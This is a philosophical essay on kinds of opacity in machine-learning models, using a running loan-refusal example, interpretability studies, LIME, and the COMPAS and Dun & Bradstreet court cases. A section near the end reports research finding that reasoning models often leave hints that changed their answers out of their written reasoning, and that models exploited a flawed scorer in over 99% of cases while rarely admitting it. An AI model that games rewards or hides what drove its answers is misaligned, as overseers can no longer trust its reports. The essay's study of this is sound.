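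Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, explains that linear models are easy to grasp because the contributions of the inputs add up and the same change in an input makes the same difference everywhere. Both remain true with 10,000 terms, but one can no longer draw the formula as a flat surface, as one can with two inputs. Räz accepts that people may also lose their overall grasp of how the inputs affect the output. He treats interpretability as a matter of degree, which falls as the number of inputs grows, and he allows that people may lose that grasp entirely beyond some threshold. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) places the difficulty fairly early, at linear models with hundreds of features and complex interactions between them.

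An applicant can still get an immediate answer to some questions. For example, a single weight shows what one more missed payment would do. Explaining why the lender refused the loan is harder. Suppose the weights are tiny and follow no pattern. For one applicant, 5,300 facts raise the score by a total of 0.53 and the other 4,700 lower it by 0.47, so the score is 0.27 + 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.33, just above the cut-off. A complete letter of refusal would list 10,000 contributions, and the applicant could understand every line and still have no usable answer.

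Some philosophers would insist that the letter does explain the refusal. Erasmus and Brunet's Indefeasibility Thesis holds that "adding complexity to an explanation" of something doesn't make that thing less explainable. By that standard, the list is an explanation however long it gets. This is compatible with Søgaard's result. Inference-opacity concerns what experts can say when they inspect a model, so the long formula can be explainable in Erasmus and Brunet's sense and still be inference-opaque.

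### Inspecting a model and taking it in

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, distinguishes three kinds of access to describe cases like the long formula. A system is tractable if a computer can carry out its operations, which is true of all these systems. It is intelligible if people can inspect it, and fathomable if they can inspect it all at once, which Lipton calls simulatability. Simple linear regression has all three properties. Long rule lists and large collections of trees are tractable and intelligible but not fathomable. Convolutional networks, which often process images, are only tractable, and Zerilli puts human beings in the same category.

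In this scheme, the formula with 10,000 terms is intelligible but not fathomable, because a person can inspect any term but cannot take in the whole. Zerilli holds that a linear model stays intelligible however large it grows. He considers neural networks opaque in a categorically different way, because their inputs interact and nobody can disentangle the effects.

Søgaard objects that linearity is the wrong test of whether a model can be understood. A small naive Bayes classifier that anyone can follow becomes nonlinear if we add a rule that prints "confident" when the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. It should then be neither intelligible nor fathomable on his reading of Zerilli, yet it is obviously simple. Søgaard also notes that people can generally translate neural networks into decision trees. If networks are always unintelligible, some trees must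 be too, and he thinks only size can explain which ones.

The first objection is not quite fair. Zerilli writes that a model is intelligible "so long as linearity is a feature", which makes linearity sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary. His own list of intelligible systems includes boosted decision trees, which are nonlinear. The objection does reveal a gap, though, because Zerilli gives no test for which nonlinear models qualify. What Räz calls additivity is a better candidate than linearity. In an additive model, the inputs contribute separately and the model sums the results. The lender could decide that the first missed payment adds 0.10 and each later one only 0.02. The formula would no longer be linear, but people could still read it term by term.

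With that amendment, Zerilli's distinction between inspecting a model and taking it in at once still holds. His claim that networks differ in kind is weaker. He calls their opacity "in-principle" because it is "practically impossible" to see how the inputs relate to the outputs. But that is also a practical limit, like the limits of memory that make a long linear formula hard to grasp, and better methods of analysis might shift it.

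### Small networks that resisted reading

A single small model that experts cannot explain would refute Søgaard's hypothesis. One network for testing the hypothesis only does addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small network of the same kind as today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network represents each number by 128 values. It has four attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the input, followed by 512 neurons. These dimensions imply somewhat over 220,000 parameters, about one for every twelve million in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

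The method that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights is not one that a person would use. The network treats each number as a rotation. On a dial with 113 marks, turning by a marks and then by b marks leads to a + b, and the wrap-around comes for free. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

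Here w is 2πk/113, and k sets how fast the dial turns. For every possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. A single slow dial with k = 1 would hardly separate neighbouring answers, because an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998 and the right answer would score 1. The network adds up the scores from five faster dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer that is one too high would score about −2.

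The evidence for this account is unusually good. The final map from neurons to answers consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, with a remainder below 0.55% of its size. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead. Replacing the network's raw scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines also reduced the error on unseen sums.

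The network performs a trivial task, but its method was unclear until researchers analysed it using Fourier analysis, a technique for splitting signals into waves. Søgaard could defend the hypothesis by replying that 220,000 parameters are far more than anyone can hold in mind, so the network was never small. He could add that experts can now explain why it gives its answers, so it is no longer inference-opaque.

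The first reply works less well for *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Several of them learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The researchers fully understand a 10-parameter network that does this for two numbers. They divided the possible inputs into six regions, worked out the formula that applies in each, and derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They think they more or less understand a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers. The next one they worked on seriously has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, but after substantial effort they had not fully understood it.

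The model's 432 parameters would fit on a page. One run takes 2,880 multiplications, which the clerk could do in 48 minutes, not counting the additions. The researchers can describe five of the model's sixteen neurons. One holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Most of the other eleven have too many strong connections for the researchers to describe them in the same way.

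This is still not a counterexample, because ARC sets a high standard. Its researchers want to deduce a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as they could estimate it by running the network on random inputs, and they consider full understanding harder still. Someone might be able to explain in general why the network picks the position it does without being able to calculate how often it is right.

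The comparison with the lender is still awkward for Søgaard. The long formula has 23 times as many parameters as this network, yet people can read it term by term as soon as they see it, so the number of parameters doesn't explain why the network is harder. The regions are a more likely reason. The linear formula has only one region, however long it is, but ARC notes that the number of regions in a network grows exponentially with depth, so checking them one at a time would be hopeless in much deeper networks.

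Søgaard could define a small model as one that fits into short-term memory. He could then keep his hypothesis, but it would apply to almost no neural network in use. He would also have to set the size limit in advance. Otherwise, anyone could defend the hypothesis against a puzzling small network by calling that network large.

Modular addition also provides a test of Søgaard's verdict about continuous values. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (Li, 2024) describes networks of the same dimensions, trained with most weights restricted to two or three values. Li had hoped that they would learn a simpler, discrete method, but they seem to have learned the same kind of wave-based algorithm, and added noise made them if anything harder to read. The first and last layers kept continuous weights, and Li could not establish exactly which algorithm the networks used.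 By Søgaard's own reasoning, removing a property from an opaque network cannot prove that the property does not contribute to opacity. But his warning that engineers will not make networks transparent by making their weights discrete held up in this case.

### Large models with short descriptions

The addition network is also a problem for the claim that size is enough to make a model opaque. Like the lender's total for ten million applicants, it takes many steps to compute but few words to describe. Decoding it made that description possible without changing the number of parameters. The lender's long formula could also turn out to have a short description. Suppose its 10,000 weights are all either 0.0001 or −0.0001. The formula is as long as before, but one sentence now describes it: the lender refuses an applicant if the facts against them outnumber the facts in their favour by more than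 300.

A sequel to the addition work shows how much can depend on finding the right description. Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime had looked dense and messy when researchers split them into the waves that had worked for addition, and multiplication seemed to need a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these were the wrong waves. Modulo 113, every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 9 by 81, one can write them as 3² and 3⁴ and add the exponents to get 3⁶, or 729, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 113. In waves suited to this structure, the same network's representation of the numbers becomes sparse, and its algorithm turns out to be addition of exponents.

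As a partial answer, Søgaard recommends summarising large networks with smaller models. He warns that shorter summaries are less faithful, much as a half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out more than a full page. This is true of models with no regularity to exploit, such as the formula with patternless weights, but not of every model. The five cosines are a very short summary of the addition network's outputs, and they did slightly better than the original. Søgaard's result about size is safest if "size" means the length of the shortest accurate description that people can use, which cannot be determined from a model's listed size.

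It is an open question how many large networks have such descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason for hope. They equate structure with compressibility, and argue that a network can handle new cases only to the extent that it has picked up structure from its training data. But they recognise that a shorter description isn't always easier to understand, as with a compressed computer file. So they add a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise. Without it, they argue, mechanistic interpretability is intractable.

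The networks decoded so far support the conjecture only modestly, because most of them perform tasks that mathematicians already understood. Decoding one network also does not automatically explain the next. According to a research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, some networks trained on modular addition use the rotation method, while others use a less intuitive method, which researchers named "Pizza", or procedures more complex than either.

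## Access to the inference: knowing why an input gave this output

The applicant who asks why the lender refused the loan wants to know how one input led to one output, and even a short, accurate description of the whole model may not tell them. Søgaard calls a model inference-opaque when experts cannot say why, in general, an input yields its output. He also defines training-opacity, where experts who inspect the model cannot say how its training data produced its parameters.

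Søgaard compares the two to ways a doctor might defend a cancer diagnosis. The doctor can point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or can say that earlier patients with the same symptoms turned out to have cancer. A model can be opaque in only one of these ways. A naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters is inference-opaque because of its size, but each parameter just records how common a word is in good or bad reviews, and anyone can recompute it from the data.

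The words "in general" make the definition demanding. A model would still be inference-opaque if an expert could perfectly explain this applicant's refusal but not anyone else's. The word "why" is looser, because several kinds of answer could satisfy it.

### Four things a person may lack

Someone who cannot say why a model gave an output may be missing any of the following:

- the computational steps, which are all the operations between the input and the output
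- the inputs that mattered, which are those that would have changed the output if they had been different
- the meaning of the internal quantities, such as the number that a particular neuron produces
- a justification, which is a reason to accept the output as correct or the decision as fair

A network with two neurons is enough to show that a person can have the steps without the rest. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with this one, where m is again the number of missed payments and h is 1 for an applicant with a landline:

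a = max(0, m − h)

b = max(0, m + h − 1)

p = 0.27 + 0.10a + 0.10b

The "max(0, …)" means a neuron outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. The applicant has one missed payment and no landline, so a is 1, b is 0 and p is 0.37, which is above the cut-off of 0.30. The lender prints these three lines of arithmetic on the refusal letter, so the applicant has every step of the calculation.

The landline never makes a difference in this network, though the applicant might conclude from the letter that it counted against them, since h goes into both neurons. With a landline, a would have been 0 and b would have been 1, and p would still have been 0.37. If there is at least one missed payment, a and b add up to 2m − 1 with or without a landline, and if there are none, both are zero. A record of one calculation doesn't reveal that the landline is irrelevant, because that depends on what the network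 would do with other inputs.

The letter also leaves the meaning of a and b unclear. Each is an odd mixture of payments and telephones that no banker uses, and only their sum tracks missed payments. The letter doesn't justify the refusal either. The missed payment may have been the bank's mistake, and even a perfect record of the arithmetic would not show whether one missed payment is a good enough reason to refuse a loan.

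The algebra that anyone can do for two neurons is impossible to do by hand for a large network. An engineer with a complete log therefore knows no more about why the input gave this output than the applicant did on opening the letter.

### How a network learns and what it has learned

The philosopher Florian Boge draws a different distinction, between how-opacity and what-opacity. How-opacity concerns the way a network changes its function in response to data, while what-opacity concerns what it has learned, meaning the features of the data that it picked up automatically and that account for its success. Boge treats these as two dimensions of one problem because he thinks the network's learning is opaque in both respects.

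Boge considers how-opacity mainly a matter of complexity and says computer simulations already had it. He considers what-opacity new. A simulation's result depends partly on its starting values, but scientists wrote the program that determines how those values affect it. With a network, patterns in the data determine the result, and the scientists may not know what those patterns are.

His main example comes from particle physics. Baldi and colleagues trained several kinds of model on simulated particle collisions to separate the interesting ones from the background. Low-level inputs were close to what detectors register, such as a particle's momentum at right angles to the beam. High-level inputs were quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Shallow networks and boosted decision trees depended heavily on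 the high-level inputs. Deep networks beat them using the low-level inputs alone, and improved only modestly when the high-level inputs were added. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the deep networks were learning the insight contained in the physicists' quantities without being given it.

To show that the two dimensions are independent, Boge looks for studies that address one through variables that have nothing to do with the other. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each layer of a network carried about the input and about the desired output as training went on. They found two phases. Information about the output rose first, and then the layers shed redundant information about the input. Their data were dots on a sphere that could have stood for almost anything, so the study was about how networks learn and had nothing to say about what. (Later work found that the result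 depends on the nonlinear functions in the network, but Boge needs only the design of the study.)

Chang and colleagues did the reverse. They reweighted simulated data about a hypothetical particle until a chosen quantity, such as the particle's mass, carried no information, then checked how much worse the network performed. In one version of the data, the network could only guess once the mass was removed. In the other, it could still separate some of the collisions until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off. The physicists learned what the network had relied on without examining its training or its internal workings.

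These studies show that researchers can make progress on one dimension while ignoring the other. This fairly modest independence is compatible with Stein and Raidl's expectation that a better understanding of learning will most likely also help people analyse the trained model, since training produces it.

Boge's terms don't correspond one-to-one to the four things the applicant may lack. The arithmetic on the refusal letter is unrelated to how-opacity, because the letter is about an inference and how-opacity is about training. What-opacity covers both which inputs mattered and what the internal quantities mean. Chang and colleagues made progress only on the inputs. They learned that the network needed the mass, but not which neurons, if any, represented it. In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim uses Boge's two terms to classify explanation methods, and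 argues that many of them mainly address the visibility of the computation and leave the learned structure largely unresolved. Gim also argues that strong trust based on explanations requires access to that structure, and that a record of good predictions can't replace this access.

Søgaard doubts Boge's claim that only deep neural networks have what-opacity. People commonly call other learned models inference-opaque, including support vector machines, which classify a new case by comparing it with selected training cases, and stacked ensembles, in which one model combines the outputs of several others. If Boge is right, Søgaard says, what-opacity must differ subtly from inference-opacity, but he doesn't pursue the point. The physics benchmark suggests that networks and other models differ in degree. Deep networks extracted more from the low-level inputs than boosted trees did, but whatever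 the trees extracted was also learned from data, not specified in advance by a physicist.

### Numbers without meanings

The applicant's trouble with a and b is what Facchini and Termine call semantic opacity in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*. A system is semantically opaque when the format in which it stores and manipulates information prevents people from giving that information a meaning. Facchini and Termine distinguish this from access opacity, in which people cannot get at the parts they need to explain, predict or control the system.

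Semantic opacity has two forms. Content opacity concerns what a system stores. Each term in a rule such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments" stands for something in the lender's files, whereas a network's weights are whatever values made the prediction error small. Inferential opacity concerns what the system does with the stored information. A person can follow the reasoning when the rule is applied, but a network's long series of multiplications may not correspond to any reasoning a person would recognise.

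Facchini and Termine list three circumstances in which semantic opacity arises, and the lender could run into all of them. First, there may be no clear interpretation, as with a and b taken separately. Second, there may be an interpretation that the person lacks the training to understand, as when a statistician tells the applicant that a neuron holds the logarithm of the odds of default. Third, the interpretation may not suit the person's purpose. "This number measures how closely you resemble the fourteenth group of borrowers" could be true and easy to understand but useless to someone preparing an appeal.

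They also hold that access opacity and semantic opacity are logically independent, though the first can cause the second. The two-neuron network supports this, since the applicant has complete access to it but still cannot say what *a* means. Conversely, a lender could announce that one internal number measures the stability of an applicant's income but keep the calculation secret.

There is more disagreement about whether a network's numbers have meanings for researchers to find. Boge allows that people can associate particular neurons with features such as edges or hues, but regards talk of a model inside the network as a metaphor. He holds that models are tools people use, so the internal model doesn't exist unless scientists construct it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations researchers can extract and understand, and that there is a well-defined sense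 in which such an explanation fits a network better or worse.

The addition network that Nanda and colleagues decoded supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view, at least in this case. The network depends on five frequencies that the researchers did not choose. Boge could reply that "rotation" is still a description that humans built to understand the weights. That may be so, but the weights ruled out most of the other descriptions they could have built, and an engineer needs no more than that to look for the meaning of a neuron.

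### Fitting a simple model around one case

An analyst can sometimes find which inputs mattered without examining the network's internals. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses LIME, a popular post hoc method that fits a linear formula to a model's outputs for many altered copies of one case. The alterations might change the salary or total debt in a loan application, or cover patches of a photograph with grey. The copies most like the original count most in the fit, and LIME then uses the formula's weights to report which inputs were important.

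The two-neuron network is small enough to do this by hand. Take six applications, with zero, one or two missed payments, each with and without a landline. The network gives 0.27 for no missed payments, 0.37 for one and 0.57 for two, regardless of the landline. Suppose the analyst counts the two applications with one missed payment twice, because they are the most similar to the refused one. The best-fitting linear formula is then:

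p ≈ 0.245 + 0.15m + 0h

The applicant can see from the zero in front of h that the landline made no difference, which the complete arithmetic did not show. The formula also gives the same decision as the network in all six cases. Fleisher calls a LIME model perfectly locally faithful when it classifies every sample near the original case as the black box does.

In other respects the formula misdescribes the network. It contains nothing like a or b. It adds 0.15 for each missed payment, while the network adds 0.10 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so the formula gives the applicant a score of 0.395 instead of 0.37. It therefore gives information about which inputs mattered, but not about the network's steps or what its internal quantities mean.

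It doesn't justify the refusal either, although reports of this kind can expose a bad justification. Fleisher describes a classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies. LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background, which happened to appear in the training pictures of wolves. A developer who learns this has good reason to distrust the classifier's outputs even when they are right.

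### Explanation or rationalisation

Critics object that a method of this kind produces a plausible story about the network and not its real reasons. Babic and colleagues, writing about medicine, called the benefit "fool's gold" and the resulting understanding "ersatz". Fleisher sets out what he considers the best version of their argument:

1. A post hoc explanation is a model that does not compute the same function as the original.
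2. It is also imperfectly faithful to the original.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So post hoc explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin supports the second premise by arguing that if an explanation matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. Her argument works for explanations that cover a model's whole range of use. It is weaker for a method like LIME, because a formula could match the network on every application similar to this one and be useless for the rest, and the lender would still need the network. But such perfect matches are presumably rare in practice, and Fleisher accepts the first two premises.

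He rejects the third by comparing post hoc explanations with idealised models in science. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. They do, and a more complicated equation accounts for this, but students who learn the simple law still understand something about gases. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by modelling pairs of bats in a repeated game. The model assumes asexual reproduction and an infinite population. Both assumptions are false, but the explanation still holds. Some philosophers even think the explanation needs these false assumptions, because they isolate one causal pattern from countless others.

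Fleisher argues that LIME misrepresents networks in the same useful ways. Its linear models are simple enough to grasp. They set unimportant inputs to zero, much as the ideal gas law sets molecular interactions to zero, which shows the user what can be ignored. They also direct attention to the causal pattern that interests the user. This pattern is in the black box, not in the world, because the analyst changes the inputs and watches what the model does. On Fleisher's account, a person understands a refusal if they accept information about such patterns and can use it.

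This is a good reply to the claim that an inaccurate explanation cannot provide understanding. It is less reassuring about any particular LIME explanation. Physicists know under what conditions the ideal gas law stops working, but an analyst who has fitted a line around one application may not know how different another applicant can be before the line misleads. LIME warns its users when it cannot find a decent fit, but a good fit on the samples does not show how far the fit extends.

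The zeros raise a further problem for the comparison. A zero in the gas law works as a signal because, as Fleisher says, any competent user recognises it as flagrantly false. The applicant who reads that the landline had zero influence cannot tell whether it had exactly none, as in the two-neuron network, or a small influence that the method rounded to zero. Doboszewski and Elder mention Sullivan's notion of "internal opacity", which fits this doubt. She uses the term in connection with whether claims about what a model would do in other circumstances capture how the model works.

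Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, put more weight on what explanations do for their users. They concede that the critics have evidence. Researchers have produced intuitively reassuring explanations for untrained networks. In another experiment, people given empty explanations reported about as much trust as people given genuine ones. Some studies found that explanations made people more inclined to defer to the machine, or made people and machine perform worse together.

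Against this, they cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Those who saw maps of the image regions that had influenced the AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who had only the black box. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In a study by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its input changed. Hatherley and colleagues count that ability as a degree of causal understanding.

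The radiologists' improvement is strong evidence that these maps can be useful, but weaker evidence that they are faithful to the model. A map could help by making a doctor look twice at the right part of the lung. Wang and Yin's results bear more directly on what the critics deny, because someone who can predict how a model will respond must know something true about it.

Hatherley and colleagues also point out that human experts often cannot report the process behind their own judgements, and that we rely on their explanations anyway. They ask why machines should face a higher standard. One reply is that the refused applicant wants to act on the explanation. In their own example, a manager turns down a proposal, citing lack of money, when the real worry is how the change would affect the manager's job. Lack of money may be a good justification, but a colleague who finds the money will still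 get a refusal.

An applicant would be in the same position if the lender named low income as the reason and the network had reacted to something else. Fleisher therefore requires a justification to be true of the decision as well as understandable to the person who receives it. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations cannot justify an output by themselves. They propose that doctors combine these explanations with other evidence, such as how reliable the system is, what data it learned from and how its makers tried to avoid bias. None of that reveals the steps behind a particular output, but it may be enough to justify a doctor in acting on that output.

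### Tracing one answer through a language model

Another response to the critics is to look inside the network. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that researchers should use biologists' strategies for discovering how organisms work to uncover the functional organisation of a whole trained system. Most results in language models are on a smaller scale, but some are detailed.

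Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They first trained a replacement that imitates the model's neurons with 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They labeled features by looking at the texts that activate them. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of the active features and how strongly each contributes to the others.

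In this case, the word "Dallas" activates features related to Texas. The words "capital" and "state" activate features that push the model towards naming a capital city. Together, these two sets of features activate others that favour "Austin". The graph also contains a weaker shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through the Texas features.

The replacement model computes something different from the original and imitates it imperfectly, so the first two premises of the rationalisation argument apply to it too. The researchers therefore tested the account by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed its Texas features and inserted California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A made-up account of the computation would probably not have predicted this answer.

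An account like this identifies the words that mattered, gives meanings to some of the internal quantities and outlines the steps, though it leaves out most of the multiplications. It doesn't give anyone a reason to believe that Austin is the capital of Texas. It also doesn't remove inference-opacity in Søgaard's sense, because it explains only one answer to one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a fraction of the model's mechanisms.

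The late-2026 work on single neurons is mainly about what they mean. Cammarata's audits and Shone and Dunlap's results both suggest that researchers can label the model's own parts, which might reduce the need for an artificial replacement with millions of features. But to explain any inference, researchers would still have to find out which neurons affected a given answer and in what combination, as they did for Austin.

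### What models write about their own reasoning

Users can also ask language models to explain their answers, and many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Both kinds of text appear to give the reader the steps, the considerations that mattered and a justification in ordinary words.

Readers should be careful with a model's explanation of its own answer, because it may describe a method the model didn't use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model combines the two and gets 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. That method is correct, but the network didn't use it.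 The description probably comes from human explanations in the training data.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought a particular answer was right. Others were hidden in the data that accompanied the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer with the hint present, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

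The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of these cases on average, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. So both models' reasoning usually left out an input that had changed the answer. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded Claude for correct answers raised its rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

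In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six tasks, they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may differ for their successors. The hints were also easy to use without any reasoning, and a model that needs many written steps to solve a hard problem may be less able to leave out what it relies on. Still, the experiment shows that fluent reasoning can omit an input that mattered, and that someone reading only the text could not notice the omission. Chen, Benton and colleagues could tell only because they had run the same question without the hint, the kind of comparison LIME makes with its altered copies.

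Unfaithful reasoning can still justify an answer. Anyone can check that 6 plus 9 is 15 and that 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9, so the schoolbook method is a good reason to accept 95 even though the network used a different one. Readers can likewise verify a mathematical proof without knowing how its author thought of it. But an applicant who receives a letter explaining why their loan was refused can check only whether the stated reason is a good one. They cannot tell from the letter whether a different fact about them decided the matter.

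## Design: systems hidden on purpose and systems nobody wrote

Critics sometimes call a lender's model opaque by design, a phrase that covers three complaints. They may mean that the lender knows how the model works and won't tell. They may mean that its staff kept no record of decisions they made while building the model, such as which old loans to train it on. Or they may mean that the model's rules came from training rather than from a person, so nobody at the lender could explain them even if they wanted to. A judge can address the first complaint by ordering the lender to disclose what it knows, but a court order can't recover unrecorded decisions or make anyone understand a network.

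### Burrell's three forms of opacity

Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy. Companies and states may hide how a system works to keep an advantage over competitors, to stop people from gaming it, or to escape regulation. The second is technical illiteracy, which remains a problem even after they publish a program, because reading code is a specialist skill. The third belongs to machine learning itself and is a mismatch between machine procedures and human reasoning. Machine learning optimises over a great many variables at once, which fits neither the scale on which people think nor the kind of meaning they look for.

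The lender's case could involve any one of these without the others. If the lender refuses to disclose its three-number formula, the opacity comes from secrecy. If it prints the formula on the letter but the applicant can't read algebra, the opacity comes from technical illiteracy. If it publishes a network with millions of weights, even a statistician will face the mismatch.

Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) think three forms are too few, and list eight sources in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*. They count more than trade secrets as intentional concealment. Governments may hide a program for security reasons, and designers hide most of a system behind a simple interface because users prefer it. A company can also bury the relevant facts in other material. For example, the lender could answer a request for its formula with forty boxes of documents in which only one page contains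 the three numbers.

Mann and colleagues suggest that anyone facing an opaque system should first ask whether somebody is concealing it, and then whether the relevant experts can understand it. This order is sensible because outsiders can't tell what other problems there are until the concealment ends.

### COMPAS and the secret weights

The best-known legal dispute about a concealed score comes from Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge then received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risks of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from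 one to ten. It rated Loomis as high risk on all three. The judge cited the assessment as one reason for ruling out probation, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement in total.

Loomis argued that using COMPAS at sentencing violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors, so he could not check the result. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It pointed out that the report listed 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, including twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could check those answers and see the scores.

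So Loomis had the inputs and the outputs but not the function between them. His complaint would have been the same however simple or complex that function was. If it was a short sum like the lender's, Northpointe could have written it out for him on a single sheet of paper. If it was a huge network, disclosure would have ended the secrecy, but he and his expert witness would still have faced the difficulties of size and meaning. A system can also be enormous but published, like Kimi K3.1 Pro. Citron's *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* calls COMPAS a "trade-secret protected black box", a phrase that refers to its secrecy and implies nothing about its complexity.

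The justices added that Loomis could dispute his scores by pointing to other facts about himself, and that the judge had seen nothing withheld from him, since both had the same copy of the assessment. But this means that the judge couldn't see the weights either. A defendant who offers other evidence of good character is disputing the conclusion without being able to find a mistake in the calculation.

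The weights would not have settled everything. The defence's expert, David Thompson, testified that the sentencing court did not know what population COMPAS compared Loomis with, or even whether it came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to go on using the scores, though not as the determinative factor, and required each report to carry four warnings:

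- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and determines scores.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Its users must keep monitoring it and adjusting it as populations change.

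Only the first warning is about secrecy. Publishing the formula would not resolve the other three, and outsiders can investigate some of them without it. Journalists at ProPublica analysed the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, without access to Northpointe's formula. They concluded that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk, which Northpointe disputed. Mann and colleagues cite this work as an example of reverse engineering, but that overstates what it did, because it showed how the scores went wrong without showing how COMPAS calculates them.

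### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A European case was closer to the refused applicant's situation. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, known in the proceedings as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes such decisions about them purely by machine.

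Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The information it sent also made her credit look very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list included the mathematical formula and CK's value for each factor. It also included other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had told the truth.

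The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not permit such a blanket exclusion.

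The judges dealt with complexity separately. A company must still explain a complicated system, but it can't do so by sending a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The press summary, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how it used them.

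Statements of that kind can reveal a secret model, most easily when the model is simple. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that the score was 0.37, that it would have been 0.27 without the missed payment, and that it would also have been 0.27 with the missed payment and a landline. An applicant who knows that the formula is a plain sum can reconstruct all of it. The constant is 0.27, the score with neither a missed payment nor a landline. The missed payment adds 0.37 − 0.27 = 0.10, and the landline subtracts 0.10. Three such answers about a network with billions of weights would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the network. A company with a simple model therefore has more reason to resist giving such explanations than a company whose model nobody can follow.

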